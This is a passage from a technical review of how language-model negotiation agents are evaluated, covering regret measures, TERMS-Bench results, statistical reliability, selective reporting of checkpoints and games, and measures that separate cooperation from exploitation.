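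Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret tends to zero, the opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Hartline explains that such a learner keeps a separate tally for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action, so after moving to Right it starts a new tally and soon detects that Middle is better. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two actions.

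Later work has made swap regret look more central. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), the converse also holds: any no-regret algorithm that opponents cannot manipulate in this way must have vanishing swap regret. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) cites a proof that in some games, standard algorithms such as exponential weights are *Pareto-dominated*, meaning another algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how hard it is to compute the best play against a learner. Even when this is hard, an opponent may be able to exploit the learner with a simple strategy, as the opponent in the example did by switching once at the right time.

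*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) mentions contract problems in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. But Hartline describes a pricing game, first analysed by Braverman and colleagues, in which the seller can take the entire surplus when the buyer learns with exponential weights or a similar algorithm.

Even low swap regret offers limited protection in bargaining. Hartline notes that stronger conditions are necessary when players have private information or move in several stages, and ordinary haggling involves both. A small swap regret can also let the opponent earn much more than the Stackelberg value. In one of his examples, the learner loses only 0.01 points by choosing the action that the opponent prefers, so a swap regret of 0.005 per round is enough for the opponent to earn 0.5 points per round above that value. In the demand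 game, the Stackelberg value is already 9 units, the most that anyone can earn, so limiting the opponent to that value does not protect the learner.

### TERMS-Bench: regret against a computed reference policy

Zhang and colleagues built *TERMS-Bench* around scripted counterparts so that they could compute the best reply, which is usually unknown in ordinary negotiations. The tested model bargains over a single price for up to ten rounds. It cannot see the counterpart's price limit, urgency or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). In each round, a formula determines whether the counterpart accepts, walks away or makes a new offer. GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words but cannot change it.

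The counterparts belong to six families:

| Family | What drives its offers | What its language reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mainly its limit, urgency and stance | Its stance |
| Taciturn | As Candid | Nothing |
| Expressive | More strongly, the model's recent concessions | Its stance |
| Strategic | As Expressive | Nothing |
| Stochastic | Moderate reactions, with large random price changes | Its stance, unreliably |
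| Adversarial | Hard bargaining, with an aggressive stance 80% of the time | Only constant pressure |

Each model played 100 episodes with each family in each of three settings, or 1,800 in all. A deal was possible in the first two settings, and the counterpart was more urgent in the second. In the third, no price suited both sides.

The reference policy starts with the correct probability of each hidden type and updates these probabilities after every move. Zhang and colleagues compute the policy backwards from the last round, comparing the expected payoffs of accepting, leaving and making each possible offer. The policy plays its own negotiations, and the counterpart reacts to its moves, so the difference between its payoff and a model's is policy regret, not external regret. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the reference policy sees the counterpart's intended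 tone directly, while the models have to infer it from the text.

The results below are for 13 language models and the best of three simple scripts. The first two columns cover episodes in which a deal was possible.

| Model | Deal rate (%) | Share of surplus (%) | Shortfall from reference policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 23.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 68.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2 | 66.0 | 27.1 |
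| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8 | 64.0 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 63.9 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5 | 61.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 60.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2 | 60.4 | 32.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1 | 60.1 | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9 | 52.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 18.9 | 77.8 |
| Script conceding 30% each time | 99.9 | 38.7 | 57.3 |

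The last two columns imply that the reference policy captured roughly nine tenths of the surplus. Even the best models therefore missed almost a quarter of what a better policy would have earned, and Doubao missed over two fifths although it closed nearly every deal. The models' ranking changed little when Zhang and colleagues retested eleven of them with Amazon price histories instead of invented prices. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.90.

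### Splitting the gap

To find out why models fall short, Zhang and colleagues ran some of them again with extra information. In one condition, the model received the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden type in each round. In another, it was told the type itself. They then split the gap between the model and the reference policy into three parts:

- **Inference** is the gain from receiving the correct probabilities.
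- **Uncertainty** is the further gain from learning the actual type.
- **Control** is the gap that remains between the informed model and the reference policy.

The study does not state the figures for control in the second row or uncertainty in the last row. They are calculated here from the other two figures in each row, since the three parts add up to 100% of the gap.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
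|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from the extra information, so its problem was using that information. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained little from the correct probabilities, but it did better than the reference policy once it knew the counterpart's actual type.

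Zhang and colleagues attribute negative control figures to the coarse grid of prices and types that the reference policy uses. But the model also has an advantage at the last step, because the reference policy is never given the counterpart's actual type. That advantage can cancel out real mistakes, so Grok's zero doesn't show that it bargained perfectly once it had the type. A better benchmark for this step would be a second reference policy that is also given the type.

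### The Adversarial family

Most models captured their smallest share of the surplus from the Adversarial family, where counterparts concede much less if the model has been conceding. Under the offer formula, an aggressive counterpart of medium urgency normally moves 16% of the way from its last offer to its limit in each round. If the model has recently been conceding 5% of the price range per round, the counterpart moves only 11% of the way in the Candid family and 3% in the Adversarial family. An aggressive counterpart is also less likely to accept an offer if the model concedes quickly or doesn't concede at all.

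A counterpart that uses pressuring language leaves less for any policy to win, just as the hard opponent in the demand game leaves only 2 units. Zhang and colleagues take the low surplus as a sign that models handle this language badly, but it could also result from the tough opponent. Measuring the shortfall from the reference policy within this one family could separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence about language is stronger for the four counterpart families that form two matched pairs. Candid and Taciturn counterparts bargain by the same rules and differ only in what their messages reveal, as do Expressive and Strategic ones. All 13 models captured less surplus when the messages were informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear for nine. A good negotiator should earn at least as much with the additional information. They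 suggest that a friendly tone led the models to concede too much.

### Regret in dollars

In another TERMS-Bench test, the model handles a merchant's purchases, with resale values, handling costs and batches of up to 50 items. The *regret rate* is one minus the ratio of the merchant's total profit to the best feasible total, with both totals taken over the scenarios where a profitable deal was possible. The best feasible profit is a stricter standard than the reference policy, because reaching it would require knowing the counterpart's limit in advance.

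Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, with a regret rate of 29%, and the best simple script earned $48,776, with a regret rate of 50%. GPT-4o-mini's regret rate was 80% because it walked away from 66% of the negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. The weakest negotiators all had average profit margins of around 26%, even though their regret rates differed by tens of percentage points, because the margin covers only the deals that a merchant makes.

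### Regret at an equilibrium

All these figures depend on the evaluator's choice of opponents. If there is no good reason to favour particular ones, the candidate policies can serve as each other's opponents, with weights taken from an equilibrium. The evaluator first has every candidate play every other and records the average payoffs. The next step is to treat the choice of a candidate as a game in its own right and find an equilibrium mixture σ\*, in which both sides draw their candidates with the same probabilities. Then

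regret at equilibrium(π) = V(σ\*, σ\*) − V(π, σ\*).

The first term is a player's average payoff when both sides draw from the mixture. No candidate can earn more than that against the mixture, so regret is never negative, and every candidate the mixture uses has zero regret. As with Nash averaging, adding an exact copy of a candidate makes no difference.

Suppose the candidates are the nine constant demands in the demand game. In one equilibrium, everyone demands 5. In another, players demand 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3. In a third, they demand 2 with probability 1/4 and 8 with probability 3/4.

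| | Everyone demands 5 | 4 or 6 | 2 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium payoff | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Regret: even-split | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Regret: timid | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Regret: hardline | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Hardline has the highest regret in the first two equilibria and none in the third, where even-split has the highest. The evaluator no longer has to choose the opponents but still has to choose an equilibrium, and should report the regrets for each one found or state the rule for selecting one. A policy can also have zero regret when both sides do very poorly. In the third equilibrium, 9 out of 16 negotiations break down because both players demand 8, yet neither the timid nor the hardline policy could earn more by changing its demand.

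## Checking whether a reported result holds

In the demand game, we can compute every policy's payoff, exploitation score and regret exactly. A language model's replies vary from run to run, so an evaluator has to estimate these figures from a sample of negotiations. The estimates can mislead if the sample is small, if the models faced different tasks, if someone picked the best of several results, or if a program parsed the replies incorrectly. Readers can find signs of most of these faults in the published numbers.

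### How many negotiations are enough

Arumugam and colleagues play 20 episodes against each opponent. Suppose negotiations with one opponent break down 60% of the time. If each episode counts as one observation, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11.

About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a measured rate of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.1 is compatible with true rates from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A comparison of two models is even less certain, because both measurements vary.

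| Negotiations per model | Example | Standard error at a rate of 0.6 | Two standard errors of the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Arumugam and colleagues, per opponent | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 50 | Duan and colleagues, per pairing | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 400 | Bergemann and colleagues, per test | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1,200 | Zhang and colleagues, where a deal was possible | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On v1, Qwen's breakdown rate fell from 0.70 before training to 0.60 after both stages. If the rate covers a single opponent, that drop is less than one standard error. If it covers all four training opponents, the drop is 1.3 standard errors when we count episodes and 2.7 when we count each episode's four rounds separately. Counting episodes is safer, because a model that demands too much in the first round may well do so in the next three.

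The error is smaller if the policy treats each opponent consistently. A policy that always breaks down with three opponents and never with the other two also has a rate of 0.6, but repeating the test would give exactly the same figure. Readers need the separate results for each opponent to tell these cases apart.

The formula fails when the measured rate is 0 or 1. If a policy refuses the hard opponent in all 20 episodes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though more episodes could change the result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small samples. For zero events in 20 trials, both intervals run from about 0% to 16%. A policy that yielded to the hard opponent in 16% of episodes would fall behind it by about 1 unit per round on average. Qwen's exploitation score of zero on v1 therefore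 doesn't rule out occasional yielding.

Arumugam and colleagues leave error bars out of their tables, but they state in the text that standard errors are typically below 5% of the mean for payoffs and between 0.02 and 0.05 for exploitation. Those figures are too small for Kuhn poker. Every hand wins or loses at least one chip, so the payoff per hand has a standard deviation of about 1 or more. Over the 360 hands against the training pool, the standard error of the average payoff is therefore at least 0.05, which is larger than untrained Qwen's average payoff of 0.03. For exploitation over 240 hands, the standard error is at least 0.13 if the score is the gap between the two sides' payoffs.

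The study does give margins for one comparison, which it uses as evidence that its training method is necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitation was 0.33 ± 0.02 when training compared whole episodes and 0.312 ± 0.011 when it compared single rounds. The difference of 0.018 is smaller than the 0.02 margin on the first figure.

The study also doesn't state whether these margins are standard deviations or standard errors. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) calls for this information and for the sources of variation that the error bars cover. For example, the error bars in one of Duan and colleagues' plots cover different ways of prompting a model, so they don't show how much results vary across repeated matches.

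Testing a policy over more episodes can't show whether a second training run would produce the same policy. The SEPO study lists a single random seed for sampling games and one for generating text. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, by contrast, trained buyers in about ten independent runs and found that they became more willing to believe sellers.

### Intervals for ratios and composite scores

Relative advantage and the safety score combine several averages, so they have no simple error formula, but *bootstrap resampling* can give a confidence interval for each. The evaluator draws whole recorded episodes at random with replacement, separately for each opponent, until each new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing whole episodes is better than drawing single rounds because the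 rounds within an episode affect one another.

The bootstrap only resamples the observed matches. For the earlier hardline policy, which reaches only one deal in 50 matches, the relative advantage is +0.6 in every resample that includes the deal and undefined in the 36% that don't. The interval therefore has zero width, although one more deal on different terms could change the score a lot. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in small samples.

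### Swapping roles and reusing scenarios

One role in a negotiation can be easier than the other. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3.5-9B bargain without knowing each other's limits, the seller got 60% of the surplus and the buyer 40%. A test in which one model always sells and the other always buys could therefore show a gap of 20 percentage points between equally good negotiators.

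Having each model play both roles keeps an advantage of the role from being mistaken for skill. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues ran every pair of models six times in each role assignment, with each model moving first in half of those runs. Duan and colleagues gave each player the first turn in 25 of 50 matches. Swapping matters in Kuhn poker, where the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even when both sides play perfectly. It makes no difference in the demand game, because both sides move at once under the same rules. The SEPO study doesn't report how often its models moved first.

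Scenarios differ in difficulty too, so it helps to give every model the same ones. Suppose two sellers each face four negotiations with different amounts of surplus:

| Available surplus | Seller A gains | Seller B gains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $60 | $10 |
| $300 | $150 | $180 | $30 |
| $500 | $250 | $300 | $50 |
| $700 | $350 | $420 | $70 |

B gains $40 more on average. The standard error of that difference is $101 if we treat the two columns of gains as unrelated samples, because the gains vary so much with the surplus. Comparing the sellers scenario by scenario reduces it to $13.

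Zhang and colleagues generated all 1,800 scenarios from fixed random seeds, so each model faces the same price limits and hidden counterpart types. The negotiations can still diverge after the first move, because the counterpart reacts to the model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also compared their trained and untrained models on the same scenarios, and checked row by row that the price limits matched. They write that differences between scenarios would otherwise dominate the comparison.

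### Opponents from the training pool

The SEPO study uses the same aggressive opponents to compute the exploitation penalty during training and to measure exploitation afterward. A low score may mean only that the model learned to handle those one or two scripts. The concern remains even if the penalty had no effect on training, because choosing the version of a model that scores best against a set of opponents also fits the model to those opponents.

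The usual sign of this fault is a large improvement against familiar opponents and little or none against new ones. Arumugam and colleagues list six metrics, including "Robust", the model's average payoff against opponents that differ from those in training. This metric could have detected the fault, but none of their results tables includes it.

A result that holds in new scenarios may still not hold against new opponents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their models on goods worth up to $10 and retested them on goods worth up to $10,000. The sellers trained with the more aggressive of two algorithms raised prices by 30% to 58% of the available surplus in every price range, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the goods. But every test used the same untrained model as the buyer, and the sellers had trained against that model, so a different buyer might have resisted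 them.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

Researchers usually save several versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Arumugam and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each game. For Gemma, it came from step 25 in the prisoner's dilemma, step 75 in the auction and in v2, and the last step in Kuhn poker.

It is reasonable to pick the best checkpoint, but its score probably overstates how good it is. If four checkpoints are equally good and their measurements vary independently, the best measurement will on average be about one standard error better than the true value. The choice of checkpoint can also change whether training appears to help. Qwen's payoff on v2 was 6.71 before training and 6.81, 4.26, 6.31 and 5.94 at the four checkpoints. The best of these is slightly above the payoff before training, but their average, 5.83, is below it.

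Qwen's results in Kuhn poker vary even more:

| Version of Qwen | Exploitation score | Payoff per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.705 | +0.033 |
| After imitation | 0.347 | −0.113 |
| Step 75 | 0.000 | −0.267 |
| Final | 0.847 | +0.031 |

The rise in Qwen's exploitability from 0.000 to 0.847 is probably too large to be chance. Arumugam and colleagues disclose the rise and advise others to monitor exploitation throughout training. But in their conclusion they say both models reached zero exploitability in Kuhn poker, without mentioning that Qwen's was above zero by the end of training.

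The zero at step 75 is also less impressive than it looks, because the exploitation score leaves out the winnings of the opponents that were beating Qwen. Qwen lost an average of 0.267 chips per hand to the training pool at that step. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so if the near-equilibrium player, which belongs to both pools, won nothing, the other two training opponents won about 0.40 chips per hand each.

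As with exploiters, a result is more reliable when researchers choose the checkpoint on one set of negotiations and test it on another. Miceli-Barone and colleagues chose theirs by average reward on a separate validation set.

### Reporting the most favourable game

The SEPO study's main negotiation table pairs Gemma with v2 and Qwen with v1. The other two combinations are in an appendix.

| Model and game | Place in the study | Exploitation: untrained → imitation → both stages | Safety score: untrained → both stages |
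|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, v2 | Main table | 0.06 → 6.03 → 0.14 | −0.32 → +2.19 |
| Qwen, v1 | Main table | 1.50 → 2.00 → 0.00 | −4.98 → −0.74 |
| Gemma, v1 | Appendix | 0.00 → 3.00 → 2.00 | −1.32 → −2.01 |
| Qwen, v2 | Appendix | 0.78 → 1.72 → 2.86 | −1.28 → −2.56 |

The safety score improved in both combinations in the main table and worsened in both in the appendix. Exploitation was lower after training in only one of the four. Arumugam and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the appendix results, and they give practical reasons for the pairing, such as Qwen's trouble with v2's answer format. But they describe these reasons as empirical, which suggests that they chose the pairing after seeing how the models did. A fair summary of training's effect on negotiation would include all four combinations.

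The choice of checkpoint also affects the study's overall results. The study's overview of exploitation covers ten combinations of model and game. Compared with the untrained model, exploitation fell in five, rose in four and stayed the same in one. These counts use Qwen's step 75 checkpoint for Kuhn poker. With its final checkpoint instead, exploitation fell in four and rose in five.

The choice of game can also decide which model looks better. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran a benchmark in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. In the basic game, Mistral-Small reached an acceptable final deal in 80% of 20 runs and GPT-4o mini in 55%. In another game from the same benchmark, Mistral-Small never reached one, while GPT-4o mini again did so in 55% of runs.

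### Replies that the program cannot read

A program has to extract a move from the model's text. In the SEPO study, extraction failed in 3% to 9% of rounds. The program then asked the model for its final action and chose the legal move whose first token (word fragment) was most probable.

A fallback move that replaces unreadable replies can look like strategy. Suppose a policy always yields to the hard opponent, but 9% of its replies are unreadable and the fallback demands 5. Those rounds break down, so the average gap falls from 6 units to 5.46. The policy seems to have become tougher, although every refusal came from the fallback. Training can also change how often replies are unreadable, since imitation teaches the answer format along with the moves. A single range of failure rates for all models and games doesn't show how much of an improvement comes from better formatting.

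Qwen's poor results on v2 may partly reflect this problem. One attempted fix stopped the model at the first demand in brackets, even if that demand was not final. The paper also gives two different limits on reply length, 256 tokens in the main text and 512 in an appendix. Gemma writes roughly 200 to 400 tokens on v2 before giving its final demand. With a limit of 256, the program would have cut off many replies and chosen the moves itself.

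Other projects handle failures differently, and each method distorts the results in its own way:

- In TERMS-Bench, the fallback accepts any offer that is at least as good as walking away, and otherwise offers the model's own price limit. A model with many failures would therefore look like a soft negotiator. Zhang and colleagues log each failure as a violation. No model had a serious violation in more than 2.1% of episodes, so the effect on their ranking is probably small.
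- Duan and colleagues count only valid matches. They report that every model completed at least 90% of its matches, but the missing ones could still bias a score if models fail more often in difficult positions.
- In the benchmark that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues reran, a model that left out the tags around its public answer exposed its private notes to the other parties. The original evaluation scored this as leaking secrets. If the leading party's last proposal was unreadable, the program used an earlier one, which inflated the success rate.

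Misread numbers can also distort an average. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests, the buyer's limit for some instant noodles was $1.70 and the seller's was $1.23, but a malformed offer led to a sale at $80.75. That price is above the midpoint of the two limits by 168 times the surplus, the $0.47 between them. One such sale would shift the average of 320 negotiations by more than half the surplus. They exclude these cases from most of their results and report how many they dropped. One set of results still includes them, and there a trained seller appears to gain 72% of the surplus, but the gain is not statistically significant. A very large average effect that isn't statistically significant is a good reason to look for outliers.

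### Whether the numbers agree with one another

Simple arithmetic can catch many errors. When breakdowns score zero, the payoff divided by the deal rate is the average value of a deal. After both stages of training, Gemma's payoff on v2 was 10.93 per round and its breakdown rate was 0.60, which implies 27.3 units per deal. But each side's three private values add up to 10, and the stock averages 2.5 of each item if all sizes are equally likely, so all the items together are worth only 25 units on average. The breakdown rate probably includes rounds against the aggressive opponents, while the payoff covers only the training pool. If so, the two columns can't be combined to work out how good Gemma's deals were.

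Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results for trained sellers fail a similar check. In any deal, the two sides' shares of the surplus add up to 1, so a seller's gain must equal the buyer's loss. In the table, one seller's price rises by 33% of the surplus, while the buyer loses 45% and the seller loses 6%. The caption therefore cannot be right that all three figures cover only cases where both the trained and the untrained seller made a deal.

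Comparing a study's text with its tables can also reveal contradictions. In the SEPO study, imitation made Gemma safer in the prisoner's dilemma according to the text, but less safe according to the table. The study also describes Gemma's relative advantage of +0.17 on v2 as the only positive one in negotiation, but Qwen scored +0.12 on the same game both before training and after imitation.

The training settings also differ between the main text and the appendix. The main text gives two attempts per opponent and a weight of 0.01 on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, while the appendix gives four attempts and a weight of 0.1. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which settings produced the published results.

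Answering some of these questions requires reading the code. According to the original paper on the construction benchmark, a deal had to exceed each party's minimum score. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the code also accepted deals exactly at the minimum and lowered the leading party's minimum by 10 points out of 100, both of which made success easier.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a negotiation policy should include:

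- the number of episodes and a separate result for each opponent, with an interval and an explanation of what it covers;
- the number of independent training runs;
- how often each model played each role and moved first, and whether all models faced the same scenarios;
- which opponents influenced training or the choice of checkpoint, and results against at least one that did neither;
- how the researchers chose the checkpoint, its results on new episodes, and the results of the final checkpoint;
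- every combination of model and game that they tried, in one table;
- the share of unreadable replies for each version of the model, and what the program did with them;
- the exact formulas, weights and settings, with the code and the individual moves.

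## Telling cooperation from being taken advantage of

Which policy is best in the demand game depends on which of the measures described so far is used. The table shows the results for the three original policies and for the policy that yields at random, which accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that the opponent gains nothing by making it. Bold marks the best result in each row.

| Measure | Accommodating | Yields at random | Even-split | Hardline |
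|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | **4.5** | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean regret | **0** | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Exploitation score (gap) | 5.0 | 3.3 | **0** | **0** |
| Safety score | −6.3 | −3.8 | **+0.6** | −0.15 |
| Relative advantage (0/0 counted as 0) | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.11 | **+0.15** |
| Breakdown rate | **0%** | 17% | 50% | 75% |
| Joint payoff, out of 10 | **10.0** | 8.3 | 4.25 | 2.5 |

The policy that yields at random earns 91% of the highest possible payoff and makes hard demands unprofitable, but it doesn't come first in any row, so a developer who chose by any one of these measures wouldn't pick it.

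The last row, *joint payoff*, is what the two sides earn together. It is not a reliable measure of cooperation, because the accommodating policy gets a perfect 10 partly by letting the hard opponent take 8 of the 10 units.

No row penalizes a policy for taking 8 units against the soft opponent. Payoff, regret and relative advantage all reward this, and the exploitation score excludes the soft opponent. Joint payoff rewards it too, because the soft opponent always demands 2 and any units the policy leaves beyond that are wasted. This is reasonable in this game, since the soft opponent gets 2 units from any deal and loses nothing when the policy takes the rest. Testing whether a policy takes advantage of weak opponents requires a weak opponent whose payoff falls when the policy takes more.

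### An opponent that gives way

A *pliable* opponent opens with a demand of 5, then always demands 10 minus the policy's previous demand. Over four rounds, with 40 units available, constant demands do as follows against it:

| Policy's demand | Policy earns | Opponent earns | Joint payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (timid) | 8 | 29 | 37 | 19 |
| 5 (even-split) | 20 | 20 | 40 | 7 |
| 8 (hardline) | 24 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
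| 9 | 27 | 3 | 30 | 0 |

The best reply is to demand 9 every time. The first round breaks down, the opponent drops its demand to 1, and the policy collects 9 units in each of the other three rounds. Compared with an even split, the policy gains 7 units and the opponent loses 17. This policy scores best of the four on payoff, regret and relative advantage (+0.8). Only the joint payoff and the opponent's payoff count against it.

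Even-split is the most cooperative policy here, although it looked wasteful against the soft opponent. A policy trained on its own payoff against such opponents will learn not to split evenly.

### The total and the split

Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' payoffs. They chose this definition for symmetric games and note that people also care about how the total is divided. They write that when several outcomes reach the maximum, the players have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem, and the answer often depends on context. In the demand game, every pair of demands that adds up to 10 reaches the maximum, including 9 and 1. Bargaining is largely about how to divide the total, which their definition leaves out, so an evaluator has to report the opponent's payoff alongside the total.

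Joint payoff can rise while the weaker side's share of it falls. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 5,000 games in which over 30 language models allocated items, bargained over treaties and divided public budgets. More capable models raised the joint payoff but also took more of it from weaker counterparts, which joint payoff alone would not reveal.

A fair opponent's payoff also gives a better baseline for judging aggression than a fixed number does. The excess, one of the two definitions of exploitation, compares what aggressive opponents earn with an assumed fair payoff of 5. We can compare it instead with what the fair opponent really earned from the same policy:

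| Policy | Fair opponent earns | Aggressive opponents earn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Yields at random | 5 | just under 5 | just above 0 |
| Even-split | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Hardline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive difference means an opponent earns more by being fair. Hardline and even-split both had an excess of −5, which made them look equally good. With the measured baseline, hardline scores 0, because it gives opponents no reason to lower their demands to 5. The two payoffs belong in the report along with the difference, since the difference can be near zero whether a policy makes deals with every opponent or with none.

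### Whether cooperation depends on the partner

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, use a similar comparison for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but they count moves instead of payoffs. Their fixed opponents are the extortionate and generous programs from the experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski. Each model plays 50 episodes of 30 rounds against each of four such programs, and two measures summarise its behaviour:

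- *Regime discrimination* is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones.
- *Conditional cooperation drop* is how often the model cooperates after a round in which both sides cooperated, minus how often it does so after cooperating while the partner defected.

The students in the original experiment had a regime discrimination of 0.34 (68% minus 34%). Tit-for-tat has a conditional cooperation drop of 1, compared with 0 for a policy that always cooperates. Regime discrimination is 0 both for a policy that always cooperates and for one that always defects, so the overall cooperation rate is needed to tell them apart.

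Jung and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The ordinary instruction-tuned models, from the Llama and Gemma families, often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Jung and colleagues call this *passive compliance*. The reasoning models tended to pursue the immediate payoff until cooperation collapsed. A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal, so the framing of the task, rather than a lack of ability, explains at least part of their failure.

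Passive compliance is a fault only if partners can adapt. Against an extortioner that never changes its strategy, full cooperation is the best reply, so a test scored by payoff would reward the behaviour that Jung and colleagues criticise. As in the earlier game, the policy minimises regret but is still exploited.

Both of their measures need repeated play, but most sales happen only once. For one-time encounters, Jung and colleagues show the model a stranger's reputation score and a short record of earlier moves, then compare how often it cooperates with strangers of high and low reputation. A negotiation test could do the same by telling the policy how a counterpart treated its previous customers.

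### Reading the results one opponent at a time

Averaging over all opponents combines behaviours we want to distinguish, so going through the opponents in order is more informative.

1. **Fair opponent.** Check the deal rate first, then the split. A policy that often fails to agree with someone who asks for half is demanding too much, and its low exploitation score then says little about its judgement.
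2. **Aggressive opponents.** Compare their payoff with the fair opponent's. If they earn more, the policy rewards aggression. If they earn less, look at what the policy gave up by refusing, which is its regret against them.
3. **Pliable opponent.** Check whether it still gets about half. The policy's own payoff is no help here, because it rises as the opponent's share falls.
4. **Reactive opponent.** Check whether the two sides return to agreement after a conflict. The cautious accommodating policy failed this test against the copycat, where it earned 7 units out of a possible 20.
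5. **Outside option.** Count every deal that is worse for the policy's client than no deal. No view about fairness is necessary to call such a deal a mistake.

Four patterns are worth recognising:

| Pattern | Fair opponent | Aggressive opponents | Pliable opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Deals, opponent gets half or more | Deals, opponent gets most | Deals, opponent gets most |
| Refusing | Frequent breakdowns | Breakdowns | Breakdowns until it gives way |
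| Preying on the weak | Deals, about half each | Deals, opponent gets most | Opponent gets very little |
| Conditional cooperation | Deals, about half each | Opponent earns no more than a fair one | About half each |

The timid policy yields, and the hardline policy refuses to. The accommodating policy makes the best reply to every opponent, so it exploits weak ones. It takes 27 units from the pliable opponent and accepts 2 per round from the hard one. Even-split cooperates conditionally but earns nothing from aggressive opponents. The policy that yields at random shows that a conditional cooperator can give up less than even-split does.

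Lerer and Peysakhovich's criteria, taken from tit-for-tat, describe the last pattern more generally. A good agent begins by cooperating, avoids being exploited, tries to return to cooperation afterwards, and is simple enough for a partner to understand. Play against fixed opponents can test the first three criteria. The fourth matters only with partners that learn, and a policy that refuses at random may do badly on it because a partner would need many rounds to estimate how often it refuses.

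### The SEPO negotiation results

These are the main negotiation results of Arumugam and colleagues. In v1, two players play the demand game for four rounds. In v2, they divide books, hats and balls that the two sides value differently.

| Model and game | Stage | Payoff | Exploitation | Breakdown rate | Safety score | NRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, v2 | Untrained | 6.04 | 0.06 | 0.70 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
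| | Imitation | 7.05 | 6.03 | 0.56 | −2.77 | −0.23 |
| | Both stages | 10.93 | 0.14 | 0.60 | +2.19 | +0.17 |
| Qwen, v1 | Untrained | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.70 | −4.98 | −0.44 |
| | Imitation | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.57 | −3.20 | −0.26 |
| | Both stages | 2.17 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.74 | −0.19 |

The study doesn't break payoffs down by opponent or report the opponents' own payoffs, so we can only partly apply the procedure. The two combinations of model and game considered here are also the more favourable of the four.

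**Gemma against aggressive opponents.** The greedy opponent requests every item, so any deal with it leaves Gemma with nothing, and Gemma loses nothing by refusing. The hardball opponent requests all items of the two types it values most, so Gemma can still get the third type. All the items together are worth about 25 points to one side on average, so a single deal with the greedy opponent in 160 rounds would raise the exploitation score by about 0.16. Gemma scored below that both before training (0.06) and after both stages (0.14), so it probably refused nearly every deal with these opponents before and after training. Training as a whole did not make Gemma harder to exploit, because the second stage reversed the effect of imitation.

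It is less clear what imitation did. The score of 6.03 fits at least two very different policies:

- Gemma always takes the type that the hardball opponent leaves and never deals with the greedy one. The hardball opponent would then lead by roughly 12 to 14 points per round, for a score of 6 to 7. Gemma would earn about 8 points per round from an opponent that pays nothing to those who refuse.
- Gemma gives the greedy opponent everything in about half of the rounds and never deals with the hardball one. The score would again be about 6, but Gemma would earn nothing from either.

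Arumugam and colleagues describe the change as over-accommodation, which fits the second policy far better than the first. Gemma's own payoff against each of the two opponents would show which policy it follows.

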